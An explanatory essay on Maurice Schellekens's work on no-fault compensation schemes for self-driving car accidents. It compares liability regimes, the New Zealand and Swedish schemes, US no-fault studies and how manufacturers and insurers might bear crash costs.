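# Maurice Schellekens on no-fault compensation for self-driving vehicle accidents

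## How crash victims were compensated before self-driving cars

Maurice Schellekens is a researcher in law and technology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. His article *No-fault compensation schemes for self-driving vehicles* (*Law, Innovation and Technology*, October 2018) starts from the common question of who is liable if a self-driving vehicle has an accident. Schellekens suggests that lawmakers might make this question redundant by setting up a no-fault compensation scheme (NFCS), which pays accident victims without first establishing that anyone is liable. He stresses that these schemes take many forms, and he sets out the main choices they raise and what each implies for policy. When he wrote, some countries had already been running such schemes for decades for accidents that people caused.

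### What liability law is for

The person hurt in an accident bears its cost at first, and liability law determines whether they can pass it on to someone else. In *Self-driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law*, Schellekens (2015) identifies prevention and compensation as the two functions of this law. The prospect of having to pay gives people a reason to take precautions, and a claim can correct those who took too few. Compensation matters most when the victim is a private person who has been injured and cannot easily bear the cost alone.

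Schellekens cites the American judge Learned Hand's formula for deciding how much precaution is enough. Under this formula, a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected damage without it, which is the size of the damage multiplied by its probability. If a careless habit carries a one in a thousand chance of a €200,000 injury, the expected damage is €200, so a €50 precaution is worth taking. Other lawyers reason from legal duties rather than efficiency.

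An ordinary crash shows how the types of liability differ. A driver glances at her phone, fails to see a cyclist crossing at a junction and knocks him down. The cyclist breaks a leg, her passenger hurts his neck, and the driver breaks a wrist.

Under fault-based liability, the driver has to pay only if she acted carelessly or wrongfully. British law takes this approach, so the cyclist needs to show that the driver was not paying attention. German law presumes that the driver was at fault unless she proves otherwise.

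Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault. Germany applies it to the holder of a vehicle, on the reasoning that whoever puts a car on the road creates a danger and should pay for the harm that results. If the driver had borrowed the car from her brother, he would owe the cyclist compensation even if he was at home at the time. France has had a comparable rule since 1985. Dutch law comes close, since the owner or holder can avoid liability only by proving force majeure, which is difficult. However, the Dutch rule protects the cyclist but not the passenger, and it does not apply between two colliding cars. In all three countries, a particular party must still be liable, unlike under a no-fault compensation scheme.

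Under product liability, a producer must pay for damage caused by a defective product. Under the 1985 EU directive, on which Schellekens relies, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given factors such as how the seller presented it, how one could reasonably expect it to be used and when it came onto the market. If our driver had seen the cyclist in time but the brakes had failed, the cyclist could have claimed compensation from the carmaker. A product does not have to be perfectly safe. Schellekens gives the example of a good luxury car that needs about 35 metres to stop from 100 km/h. A shorter stopping distance would probably prevent some accidents, but nobody could reasonably call the car unsafe. A producer also avoids liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

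In practice an insurer usually pays. Third-party insurance pays what the insured owes to someone else, so it depends on the insured being liable. If a driver is liable for a crash in which she breaks her wrist and a cyclist breaks a leg, her third-party policy covers the cyclist's injury but not hers, because nobody owes her compensation. First-party insurance pays for the insured's own loss, or that of others the policy covers, without anyone having to establish liability. An insurer that has paid a victim may then have recourse, the right to recover the money from whoever is responsible.

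If the car was driving itself, a court will rarely find that the person in the front seat caused the crash, even if she was reading, because the car allowed her to. Attention shifts to why the control system failed to detect or avoid the cyclist, and so to the possible liability of the company that built the car or the system. Strict liability of the holder limits this shift, since the cyclist can still claim from the holder. But the holder's insurer may seek recourse against the manufacturer, and a holder who is hurt in her own car, with no other vehicle involved, may have nobody but the manufacturer to sue. Schellekens expects some of the same shift even for cars in which a human has to supervise the automation, because supervising is a passive task in which people lose concentration, and a manufacturer may have to design for that. His 2015 article is mainly about whether manufacturers'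 exposure to liability delays the launch of safer cars.

### New Zealand

New Zealand has gone furthest in separating compensation from liability. In 1967, a royal commission under Owen Woodhouse recommended replacing civil claims for personal injury with a single scheme, and parliament passed the first Accident Compensation Act in 1972. The scheme covers accidental injuries in general, including those on the road. Connell (2019), in *Community insurance versus compulsory insurance*, notes a few exclusions, such as injuries suffered while committing a serious crime. The scheme mostly leaves out illness because the commission considered injury the more urgent need and thought sickness could be added later.

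After the crash at the junction, the cyclist, the passenger and the driver would all apply to the scheme. None of them would have to show who caused the collision, and the driver would still be covered even though she glanced at her phone. Those who met the criteria in the statute would receive treatment, compensation for lost earnings, a lump sum for any permanent impairment, and social and vocational rehabilitation. People still dispute claims, but over whether the statute covers an injury rather than who was to blame for it.

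Levies fund the New Zealand scheme, and New Zealanders have argued for decades about what kind of payment a levy is. Some see the scheme as what Connell calls community insurance, in which the whole community takes responsibility for its injured members. Others see it as simply a compulsory accident policy, which those who create the risk should pay for. The Woodhouse report leaned towards the first view but still proposed that drivers make an additional contribution. Employers also pay levies, and legislators tried to use these to keep some of the preventive function of liability law. The 1972 Act allowed the scheme to double an employer's levy, or to halve it, if the employer's accident record was "significantly" worse or better than the norm for its class. That condition proved unworkable, so Parliament replaced it with a broad discretion, which the scheme's administrators used cautiously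 in the early 1980s and stopped using a few years later without stating a reason.

In return for this cover, section 317 of the Accident Compensation Act 2001 bars injured people from suing for personal injury that the scheme covers. People can still sue for exemplary damages, which punish the wrongdoer rather than compensate the victim, and for psychiatric illness that the scheme does not cover.

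The bar protects manufacturers as well as motorists. If the brakes failed because of a defect, the cyclist would receive the same entitlements from the scheme and could not claim compensation for his leg from the carmaker. Two New Zealand legal scholars, O'Sullivan and Tokeley, asked in the title of a 2018 article whether the scheme is "a let-off for manufacturers", and for injury compensation it largely is. This is a side effect when a human is driving, but with a self-driving car the manufacturer is the party whose precautions matter most, and such a bar would remove the main private claim against it.

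### Sweden

Under Swedish traffic insurance, victims can still sue but have little reason to. Every motor vehicle must carry first-party insurance, which covers damage rather than liability. In broad terms, Schellekens explains, people travelling in a vehicle typically claim under that vehicle's policy, while people outside, such as pedestrians and cyclists, claim under the policy of the vehicle involved in the accident. In our crash, all three victims would therefore claim from the one car's insurer, which would pay without anyone having to establish that the driver was liable.

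If there had been a second car, each car's occupants would have claimed from their own vehicle's insurer. Responsibility can still matter after the victims have been paid, because a traffic insurer may try to reclaim its costs from the traffic insurer of the motorist who caused the accident.

A Swedish victim may still sue the person responsible, but victims hardly ever do, because claiming from the insurer is much easier. The scheme is therefore far less drastic than New Zealand's. Schellekens took this as a sign that a country could add Swedish-style insurance to its existing liability law without abolishing anything.

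Schellekens also lists drawbacks of the Swedish scheme. Motorists pay for their own protection and not for the harm they do to others, which may seem unfair, although as a group they would also pay under compulsory third-party insurance. Liability largely loses its preventive effect, though higher premiums for accident-prone vehicles, such as heavy motorcycles, restore part of it. Making claims easier may also lead to more of them. This burden on Swedish traffic insurers is eased somewhat because the country's extensive social insurance bears many accident costs and cannot reclaim them from the insurers. Schellekens regarded Sweden as the exception in Europe, where compulsory motor insurance is otherwise third-party insurance.

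### What no-fault motor insurance has cost

Most of the figures on no-fault insurance come from the United States. Massachusetts introduced it in 1971, and 16 states had it by 1975. Drivers in these states buy first-party cover for their injuries, and the law restricts lawsuits to cases above a threshold, which is a sum of money in some states and a description of how serious the injury must be in others. The reformers hoped to spend less on lawyers and courts.

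The savings did not last. Schellekens cites a 2010 research brief, *What Happened to No-Fault Automobile Insurance?*, by the non-profit research organisation RAND. According to the summary in RAND's *No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, the brief's explanation is that no-fault insurers pay for more medical services than insurers in states with ordinary liability law, and pay more for the same care. Insurance Journal (2010), reporting on the larger RAND study behind the brief, says injury costs under no-fault were 12% higher than in the liability states in 1987 and 73% higher in 2004. Over the same years, the two groups of states became more alike in how often people litigated and how much they received for pain and suffering, according to RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, so no-fault also lost much of its intended advantage.

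*How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* (2015) used a national survey of consumer spending to compare changes in household spending on car insurance between states that altered their rules and states that did not. Spending fell by 12% after a state repealed no-fault.

Much of this might not apply in Europe, because the American increase came mainly from medical bills, and in Sweden social insurance covers many of the costs of an accident. Michigan kept its no-fault system but introduced controls on medical costs, and the average cost of injury claims dropped sharply in 2022, according to an insurance-industry paper quoted in Autobody News' *Michigan's Auto Insurance Reform Law Reducing Costs, Paper Finds*. This hints that the price of care matters more than the absence of fault, though one year of industry figures is thin evidence. Schellekens thought the net effect on cost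 was unclear, and added that the extra money may be well spent if it goes to victims, with less of it going to lawyers.

### Whether drivers became less careful

Critics of no-fault insurance have also argued that it causes accidents. A driver has less reason to be careful if she need not fear a claim and the insurer will pay for her own injuries even when she is at fault. Research on this question concerns human drivers, whose care matters less once a control system does the driving, but it offers a rare opportunity to measure how safety changes when a legislature cuts back liability.

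Early studies disagreed about whether no-fault laws made fatal accidents more common. The economist Elisabeth Landes reported in 1982 that they had. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund reworked her analysis for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and did not find the increase. They objected that she had left out changes in drinking ages, speed limits and helmet laws. Gallo (1984) used a simpler method in a US Department of Transportation study, *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance on Fatal and Injury Accident Rates*. He took accident rates per 100 million vehicle miles from 1967 to 1981 and divided each no-fault state's rate before the law changed by its rate afterwards. He then did the same, for the same years, for the 34 states that had kept ordinary liability law. The two groups differed by about 0.7% for fatal accidents and 1.5% for accidents with injuries, and neither difference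 was statistically significant. Georgia was the only no-fault state that stood out on fatal accidents, and its rate had fallen by more than the average. Gallo concluded that no-fault had no measurable effect.

His test could not have detected an effect on fatal accidents smaller than about 7%, and the best-known later estimate is just below that. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They saw that most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory at the same time, so earlier researchers had measured two reforms at once. To separate them, they compared no-fault only with states and years in which drivers had to carry insurance under ordinary liability law. In that comparison, no-fault was associated with about 6% more traffic deaths, which they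 translated into 2,400 to 3,200 lives in the United States, depending on the year. When they looked only at a four-year window around each change in the law, the estimate became smaller and was no longer statistically significant, which they attributed to the much smaller sample.

Cohen and Dehejia also found that traffic deaths rose by about 2% for every percentage point by which compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured motorists. Both fault-based and no-fault insurance remove part of the financial reason to drive carefully. Cohen and Dehejia did not conclude that states should abandon compulsory insurance, since it also compensates victims, and they accepted that lower administrative costs might justify no-fault despite the additional deaths.

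Other studies have found similar numbers. *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) used fatality rates from all states for 1968 to 1994 and allowed for the possibility that states that chose no-fault already differed from the rest. Its estimates, as reported by the Wharton business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, range from 5.5% to 9.9% more deaths under no-fault. *Three Essays on Insurance* (Ghazal, 2008), a doctoral thesis, compared four Canadian provinces that had adopted no-fault with three that had not, and found about 5% more fatal accidents overall under no-fault. The increase was 6.29% in Quebec and Manitoba, where victims cannot sue for bodily injury, however serious. It was 4.11% in Saskatchewan, which allows claims above a certain sum. Ghazal found no significant effect on fatal accidents in Ontario, which allows claims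 for injuries that meet a legal description. Four provinces are a small sample, but this order is what we would expect if the threat of a lawsuit makes people drive more carefully.

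## 2015: the argument that liability law delays safer cars

Fear of lawsuits can make drivers more careful, but it can also lead manufacturers to keep self-driving cars off the market until they are even safer. In his 2015 article, Schellekens asks when this delay does more harm than good and how compulsory insurance could shorten it. He wrote the article for RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project, when Google was testing a car without a steering wheel or pedals and most predictions put the first sales of automated cars between 2020 and 2025. He focuses mainly on cars that let the person inside stop watching the road, including those that may ask them, well in advance, to take over again.

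### Two safety thresholds

With a familiar product, people know roughly how much safety EU law entitles them to expect. Nobody had that experience with self-driving cars, so Schellekens compares them to the nearest familiar product, the human-driven car. He assumes that Europeans would not accept less safety than they already have, so a self-driving car should be at least as safe as a human-driven one. But some people drive much better than others, and machines fail in different ways from people. A self-driving car does not get tired or drunk, but its sensors may miss something that any driver would see.

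He therefore distinguishes two thresholds. A car reaches the lower one when it is statistically safer than human drivers, with fewer and less severe accidents overall. It may still have accidents that a good driver would have avoided. It reaches the higher one when it is at least as good as the best human driver, so that it has only accidents that even the best driver could not have prevented. Schellekens thinks nobody could reasonably object to such a car on safety grounds.

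In an invented example, human drivers in a small country have 1,000 serious crashes a year. The best driver could have avoided 900 of them, and nobody could have avoided the other 100. Self-driving cars would avoid all 900, but faults in their sensors and software would cause 300 new crashes that a good driver would have avoided. If these cars replaced all human drivers, the country would have 400 serious crashes a year instead of 1,000. The cars would be far beyond the lower threshold but far short of the higher one, since a good driver would have avoided three quarters of their crashes.

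The country gains from allowing these cars at once. If the manufacturers instead spent three more years eliminating the 300 new crashes, 1,800 crashes that the imperfect cars would have prevented would happen in the meantime. Schellekens does not object to manufacturers waiting until they reach the lower threshold. He uses "chilling effect" to mean the further delay after that point, when the cars are already statistically safer, to the extent that fear of liability and bad publicity causes it.

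In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves found that introducing self-driving cars when they are just better than human drivers, rather than nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. This supports the claim that delay is harmful, whatever its cause.

### Why manufacturers would wait

Courts judge one crash at a time, but the lower threshold concerns the whole fleet, and only large-scale use can produce the statistics to show that a car meets it. Schellekens therefore thinks that courts may ask the easier question of whether an average or good human driver would have avoided the particular crash. That question is also appealing because it is hard to defend a car that did worse than a good driver.

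In our example, the manufacturers would lose 300 of the 400 cases. Pointing to the 600 crashes a year that no longer happen would not help them. They paid for very few of the original 1,000 crashes, since drivers and their insurers bore most of that cost. Safer cars would therefore benefit the public but increase what manufacturers pay for crashes.

The other factors in the EU directive do little to help manufacturers. One is how the seller presents the product, and a marketing department will naturally praise the car, which raises expectations of its safety. Another is how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and the Dutch Supreme Court decided in 1973 that a manufacturer has to allow for users who do not take every precaution. Disclaimers don't easily protect manufacturers either. In a 2004 case about an airport manager, the same court held that the adequacy of a warning depends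 on whether it can be expected to make people avoid the danger. Legal scholars think this applies to products too, so a disclaimer that people will predictably ignore does not make a defective car acceptable.

Manufacturers also worry about bad press. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, quote Dieter Zetsche, then head of Daimler, as saying that the public would not tolerate self-driving cars even if they caused a tenth as many deaths as conventional ones, and that "they will have to be a hundred times better". If Zetsche is right, part of the delay would remain no matter how lawmakers changed liability. Schellekens includes publicity in his definition of the chilling effect, but his remedy mostly addresses the legal part.

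### Insurance as the remedy

Schellekens wants manufacturers to face enough liability to keep them careful, but not so much that they hold back cars that would save lives. He proposes that compulsory insurance pay the victim, who would then have little reason to sue the manufacturer. The insurer would keep its right of recourse, so it could still pursue a manufacturer that sold substandard cars.

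This depends on how insurers would use that right. In our example, insurers would pay for 400 crashes a year rather than 1,000. Schellekens expects them to see that the manufacturers have saved them money, and to be less keen to pursue a conscientious manufacturer that has had bad luck. He also thinks a dispute between an insurer and a manufacturer would be less emotional than one involving an injured person.

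The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that manufacturers will launch only cars that are statistically safer than human drivers. Schellekens thinks this is reasonable because neither the public nor manufacturers want less safe cars, and because recourse would remain available against a manufacturer that launched them. As a rough measure of safety, he suggests comparing what insurers pay out per kilometre for automated and human-driven cars. This reflects both how often accidents happen and how severe they are, but a lower total could come from fewer but more severe accidents, which people might find unacceptable, or from many more minor ones. Compensation may also be a poor guide to the severity of an injury. He leaves it to public debate to improve the measure and decide how much damage is acceptable.

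Schellekens also assumes that insurers want fewer accidents. An insurer in a competitive market cannot simply raise its premiums, so it profits by paying out less. Without much competition, it might prefer more damage, because it could charge higher premiums and increase its turnover. He says that only empirical research could establish how strong these effects are.

Even a competitive market may not produce the restraint Schellekens hopes for. An insurer benefits from safer cars, but it also benefits from recovering its money whenever it has a good claim. If courts ask whether a good driver would have avoided the crash, the insurers in our example would have a good claim in 300 cases a year, and an insurer that did not pursue them would have higher costs than its rivals. Schellekens accepts that some insurers may behave opportunistically and presents his remedy as a way to contain the problem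 rather than a guarantee.

He also sets two conditions for any solution. Liability law must still prevent accidents and compensate victims, and the solution must apply throughout the EU so that people can take their cars across borders. The first condition rules out simply exempting manufacturers. The American scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell had argued in 2010 that market forces can make product liability unnecessary, since buyers avoid products with a bad reputation. Schellekens replies that this works only where safety regulation is strong, and regulators did not yet know what to require of a self-driving car. In February 2015, the British government chose a code of practice for testing such cars because certification rules would have been too difficult and slow to write.

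Insurers might hesitate to cover self-driving cars without accident data, but without insurance the cars would not be on the road to produce that data. Schellekens does not expect this to be a serious obstacle, because manufacturers introduce automation step by step. Insurers could already learn from features such as lane keeping and advanced cruise control.

### Three legal bases for the insurance

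Compulsory motor insurance can be based on the liability of the driver, on the liability of the vehicle's holder, or, as in Sweden, on no liability at all. Schellekens sets driver liability aside. Whether fault-based or strict, it can work while a person still does much of the driving, but it makes less sense as that person's role shrinks, and eventually there may be no driver.

Holder liability avoids the argument about whether the human or the machine was driving. The holder is liable either way, and compulsory third-party insurance pays. Germany and many other countries already have this system, along with funds for the victims of uninsured vehicles, so they could easily extend it to automated cars.

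However, the rules differ between countries. The Dutch rule does not cover a collision between two cars, so the victims would have to prove that a driver was at fault or bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer. A product liability claim would expose the manufacturer again and bring back the chilling effect. There is also no cover for a holder hurt in their own car. Lawmakers could leave this gap open, and Schellekens thinks the remaining risk to manufacturers might be too small to affect innovation. They could also close it by making first-party cover compulsory, which would bring the system closer to Sweden's.

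Swedish-type insurance would give fewer victims a reason to sue the manufacturer. It also puts less pressure on drivers to be careful, but Schellekens suggests that other countries could require it only for automated cars, where that matters less.

Schellekens concedes that no-fault compensation could be expensive, particularly in countries with less generous social insurance than Sweden. If an automated car collided with a human-driven one, the automated car's insurance would have to cover all the damage. Owners might then pay higher premiums for cars that are supposedly safer. This would be hard to justify and could put buyers off, in which case the scheme would itself delay the adoption of safer cars.

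Schellekens still concludes that Swedish-type insurance deserves serious consideration if the EU harmonises its rules. In addition to the chilling effect, he argues that the system is simple to administer and that more of the money reaches victims. He does not work out what it would cost in a country with less social insurance than Sweden, though much of the case for it depends on that cost.

### Whether liability slows innovation

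Schellekens does not measure any delay. He supports his claim that manufacturers hold cars back until they meet a higher standard by citing his own unpublished report of a meeting with RoboLaw stakeholders in Munich in October 2013. According to the same report, a representative of a major carmaker said at the meeting that the company would assume complete liability when necessary. This seems to conflict with the idea that fear of liability keeps carmakers from launching, although a company could say it and still wait until it expected few claims. Schellekens acknowledges in a footnote that not everyone believed the risk of a chilling effect in Europe was large.

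Dawid and Muehlheusser, two economists who cite his article, built a mathematical model of the problem. In it, a single company decides how much to invest in the safety of a self-driving car, when to launch it and what to charge. They set many of the model's values from American data, such as 7.4 insurance claims a year for every 100 conventional cars, and then varied the share of accident damage the company has to pay. A larger share led to a later launch and slower progress on safety in the early years, but to safer cars in the long run. Above 29%, the company never developed the car.

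Dawid and Muehlheusser deliberately chose investment costs that would produce such a cut-off, so the 29% is not an estimate of what would happen in reality. The direction of the effects is more informative and supports Schellekens' view that liability can delay a launch. But the model also casts doubt on his assumption that manufacturers will launch only statistically safer cars. With no liability, the company launched when its cars had about 12 accidents a year per 100 vehicles, well above the rate for conventional cars. This is a reason to keep recourse, as he proposes.

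Dawid and Muehlheusser also tried a rule under which the company is not liable once its cars meet a fixed safety standard. This encouraged the company to invest faster to reach the standard. If part of the chilling effect arises because companies don't know which threshold a court will apply, lawmakers might therefore reduce the effect by setting one, provided they know enough to do so.

Medical devices offer some evidence from real companies. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied what happened after Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Many patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied Vitek with a polymer. Fearing similar lawsuits, a growing number of other suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices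 between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because the lawsuits concerned them. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others.

This is strong evidence that a chilling effect can occur and can spread to products nobody has sued over. Congress responded in 1998 by exempting suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. But implants were a small part of the suppliers' business, so they lost little by leaving. The closest parallel in the car industry would be a supplier of general-purpose components. A company whose future depends on self-driving cars has much more reason to stay.

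In a later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo studied companies that were themselves sued. They followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020 and matched major lawsuits with the firms' new-product applications to the American regulator. While a case was active, about seven years on average, defendants were about 40% less likely to apply for a new product in the same category. Applications recovered soon after the case ended. The firms did not submit fewer applications in other categories or file fewer patents.

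The firms were slower to launch new medical devices, but those they introduced during or after the litigation were safer than earlier ones. Schellekens likewise expects car manufacturers to use the additional time to improve their cars. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many people the existing product harms in the meantime, and human-driven cars harm many people.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that liability can encourage innovation. Among the American manufacturing firms they studied, average liability costs raised research and development intensity by 15%, and the effect became negative only when these costs were very high. But liability might lead a firm to spend more on research and still launch later.

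### What has delayed self-driving cars in Europe

In June 2026, Digital Journal's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* reported that trials of self-driving taxis would start across the continent over the coming months, seven years behind schedule. Liability is only one of several explanations for the delay. Industriemagazin's *Fahrerlose Robotaxis* lists unresolved liability questions alongside narrow streets and strict rules. In London, Uber and the British company Wayve held a party on 3 September that the first invitations had described as celebrating the city's first autonomous rides, but the service was not ready to launch. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, attributes the London delay to infighting at the transport authority, technical problems and a power struggle in City Hall.

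In 2015, Schellekens assumed that everything except safety stayed the same, which set aside other influences on when a car is launched. He noted that competition might bring a launch forward and that nervous motorists might delay it. He also described technical problems unrelated to the law, such as sensors that struggled in poor light and Google's dependence on detailed maps. Time spent solving these problems counts as a chilling effect only if the cars were already statistically safer than human drivers. Showing that liability had delayed a particular car would require claims data from deployed cars, to establish when it became safer than human drivers, and evidence of why the manufacturer still held it back.

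## 2018: the case for no-fault compensation and the choices it leaves

In 2015, Schellekens proposed using insurance to soften the effects of a liability system that would stay in place. By 2018, he was asking whether it was still necessary to determine who is liable. In the abstract of *No-fault compensation schemes for self-driving vehicles*, he argues that such schemes can take over functions traditionally performed by liability law, at least for self-driving vehicles. The full text is not openly available online, so this section relies on writers who cite it for the rest of his argument.

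### How far the question of liability disappears

Working out who is liable for a crash is usually cheap when a human was driving. Morgan explains in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* that insurers in England and Wales settle most crash claims before trial, often using rough rules about fault. If a claim reaches court, the judge normally uses common sense to decide whether the driver was careless, without hearing from experts.

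When a self-driving car causes an accident, the mistake might come from the vehicle, the control software, its training data, a later update, or another system that sent the car information. A victim would need experts to find out, and for a minor injury their fees could exceed the compensation. Morgan concludes that claims against manufacturers are a poor substitute for the ordinary claim against a careless driver. A scheme that pays victims without establishing who is liable therefore saves them more trouble with self-driving cars than with conventional ones.

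But the question of liability may disappear only for the victim. In *Liability for Self-Driving Cars*, a short article on British law, Ciacli reports that Schellekens treats Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 as a no-fault compensation scheme whose main purpose is to protect victims. Under that law the insurer pays first and can then sue the manufacturer. A no-fault scheme in Schellekens's sense can therefore include recourse, and the insurer and the manufacturer may still argue about liability long after the victim is paid.

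*The Self-Driving Car* (2022), a review of 41 papers on self-driving cars and the law, supports this reading. It groups his article with two others that suggest paying victims immediately while the other parties consider or litigate liability. Because it describes the three works together, it is weaker evidence of his own position.

Neither source shows whether Schellekens still considered recourse essential. In 2015, he wrote that "some recourse against manufacturers is needed", but the 2018 abstract does not mention recourse. He also expresses no preference there for any country's scheme. He lists prevention alongside insurance among the article's keywords, so he evidently saw these schemes as more than a way to pay victims.

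Lawyers also disagree about the label. Morgan describes the British law as strict liability of the insurer, because the statute names a party that has to pay. The victim receives the same money whether the law is called strict liability or no-fault compensation. How a scheme will work depends more on whom it covers, who funds it, whether victims can still sue and whether anyone can recover the money from the manufacturer.

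### The main choices

Schellekens does not list the choices in his abstract, but he discussed versions of these four in 2015. Other writers have since added options he did not consider then.

Lawmakers can extend a scheme to all traffic accidents or, as Schellekens had suggested for Swedish-style insurance, limit it to automated cars. The narrower scheme creates an awkward difference between victims. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car would receive compensation without proving fault, while a cyclist with the same injury from a human-driven car might have to prove that the driver was careless. Morgan objects to the British law for this reason, arguing that the law should not favour one technology over another when the risks are equal.

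Lawmakers must also decide which losses to cover. They can limit a scheme to injuries, as New Zealand does, or also cover property damage. They can compensate each victim's actual loss or set fixed amounts, which are quicker to calculate but give some victims less than they lost.

In Schellekens' 2015 proposal, the owners of automated cars would fund the scheme through their premiums. Manufacturers could pay instead, and *The Self-Driving Car* describes the schemes under discussion as manufacturer-funded. RAND (2022) looked at national and state versions of no-fault insurance, and at a mixed model in which manufacturers insure themselves and offer insurance to their customers. Who pays may matter little, because manufacturers can add their contributions to the price of the car, but it matters much more whether those with safer cars pay less.

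A scheme can also replace lawsuits, as in New Zealand, or supplement them, as in Sweden. Replacing lawsuits would give manufacturers more certainty, but victims would lose a way to hold companies to account. A chapter in *Autonomes Fahren*, a handbook on automated driving, points out that a lawsuit is a sanctioned way to do this and is "still preferable to sabotaging that company's products". The chapter accepts limits on lawsuits only if lawmakers also extend insurance.

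The same chapter contains a good argument for separating compensation from liability. If injured people can get money only by suing the manufacturer, courts may stretch product liability to help them, making the law a less reliable guide to how safe a product has to be. Once an insurer has paid the victim, a court can concentrate on whether the car was unsafe.

A country could bar victims from suing the manufacturer and still give the fund that paid them a right of recourse, which would let it sue the manufacturer to recover its money. It could also limit recourse to manufacturers whose cars fell below a set standard. This would write into law the restraint that Schellekens had hoped insurers would show.

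### One crash under three schemes

Suppose a self-driving car fails to recognise a cyclist at dusk and hits her. Her treatment and lost earnings come to €80,000, and a court would award her another €20,000 for pain and suffering. A fault in the car's software caused the accident, although nobody knows this at first.

Under the first scheme, the car carries compulsory first-party insurance and the insurer has recourse against the manufacturer, much as Schellekens proposed in 2015. The insurer pays the cyclist €100,000. If its experts trace the fault and prove that the car was defective, it recovers the money from the manufacturer. Otherwise the insurer bears the cost, which motorists ultimately pay through their premiums.

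The second scheme is a public fund that replaces lawsuits. All vehicle owners pay a levy into the fund, which does not cover pain and suffering. It pays the cyclist €80,000, and she bears the other €20,000. The fund has no right of recourse, so the manufacturer pays nothing even if its software turns out to be at fault.

Manufacturers finance the third scheme, which also replaces lawsuits but covers the whole €100,000. How much each manufacturer pays depends on how the fund sets contributions. If they contribute according to market share, a manufacturer with 20% of the market pays €20,000 for this crash and its competitors pay €80,000. If they contribute according to the claims involving their own cars, the manufacturer of the car in this crash pays the full €100,000 through higher contributions, without anyone having to prove a defect.

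In all three schemes, the cyclist is paid soon after the crash and does not have to find out what went wrong. The manufacturer pays between nothing and €100,000 for the same fault, depending on the scheme.

### Whether manufacturers would still prevent accidents

The main objection to no-fault compensation is that manufacturers would have less reason to make their cars safe. The studies of human drivers under no-fault insurance suggest that this kind of effect can occur, but they are little help in estimating its size for a company that designs software.

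Suppose the software fault would cause 50 such crashes in total and the manufacturer could fix it for €2 million. The crashes would cost €5 million, so by Learned Hand's formula the manufacturer should fix the fault. Fixing it would save the manufacturer nothing under the public fund, and €1 million, less than the repair costs, under contributions based on market share. It would save the full €5 million if contributions were based on the manufacturer's own claims. With insurance and recourse, the repair pays for itself only if the manufacturer expects insurers to recover more than 40% of what they pay out.

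In 2015, Schellekens had mentioned another benefit of liability: people may trust a manufacturer not to economise on safety if they know it will have to pay for unsafe products. A scheme that removes manufacturers' liability might therefore make people more reluctant to use the cars, even if it compensates them generously.

#### Recourse

Morgan gives the most detailed reply to this objection. He argues that an insurer that pays first becomes an indirect regulator of manufacturers. It has lawyers and money, it sees many similar accidents, and it can combine claims that no individual victim would find worth pursuing. A cyclist with a €5,000 injury cannot pay experts to examine the software, but an insurer with 50 such claims might, and it may also fight a case to set a precedent.

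However, an insurer that takes over the victim's claim faces the same legal difficulties as the victim. Under British product liability law, a car has to be defective when the manufacturer supplies it, which is a problem if an update or the system's own learning causes the fault later. It is doubtful whether software delivered over the internet counts as a product at all. The defence for undiscoverable defects may also protect the manufacturer, since an accident may be the only way to discover some faults in machine learning. Ciacli notes, citing Schellekens, that there are few claims under the British statute in any case.

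Morgan also expects accidents in which the car does something that would be careless in a human driver, although no designer was careless and the car is not legally defective. The insurer would then bear the cost permanently. Ciacli finds this tolerable because insurers can absorb failed claims more easily than victims can. That is a good reason to have insurers pay, but having them pay does not make the manufacturer more careful.

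In 2015, Schellekens worried that insurers might pursue manufacturers too eagerly. Morgan's analysis suggests that insurers' claims might often fail. These problems partly offset each other, since manufacturers that seldom lose such claims have less reason to delay a launch. But they also have less reason to fix a fault. How courts judge defects in self-driving software will largely determine which problem is worse.

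#### Premiums and contributions based on risk

Insurers can also influence manufacturers without suing them, by charging more to cover a model that crashes more often. If 20,000 cars have the faulty software, its 50 crashes add an average of €250 per car to insurers' payouts. Buyers who compare premiums will want a lower price for that model or choose another, so the manufacturer has a reason to fix the fault even if nobody can prove it was a legal defect.

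This works well for a cyclist, who claims from the insurer of the car that hit her, but less well when two cars collide under the Swedish system, because people in a conventional car claim from that car's insurer. If a self-driving car was responsible, the injuries it caused would count towards the conventional car's premiums unless the insurers settled the cost between them. So even a scheme that relies on premiums may need somebody to decide who was responsible.

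A fund can avoid that decision by charging each manufacturer for every crash involving one of its cars. But it may then charge them too much. In the earlier example of a small country, manufacturers would pay for all 400 crashes a year rather than the 300 they expected to lose in court. The contributions would be more predictable than lawsuits, but a manufacturer might still delay launching a car that was already safer than human drivers.

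The fund would also need enough crashes to distinguish a dangerous system from bad luck. New Zealand's attempt to adjust employers' levies to their accident records shows that such a rule can be hard to apply. It is easier to apply to self-driving cars, since thousands of them may run the same software and record what happens before a crash. Insurers and funds can use these records only if manufacturers have to share them, and Morgan notes that Britain's 2018 law did not address such sharing.

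#### Safety regulation

A regulator can order a manufacturer to fix the software no matter who pays for the crashes. It could also act before the first accident, whereas recourse and premiums mostly respond to damage after it happens. If regulators did this well, a compensation scheme would not need to prevent accidents.

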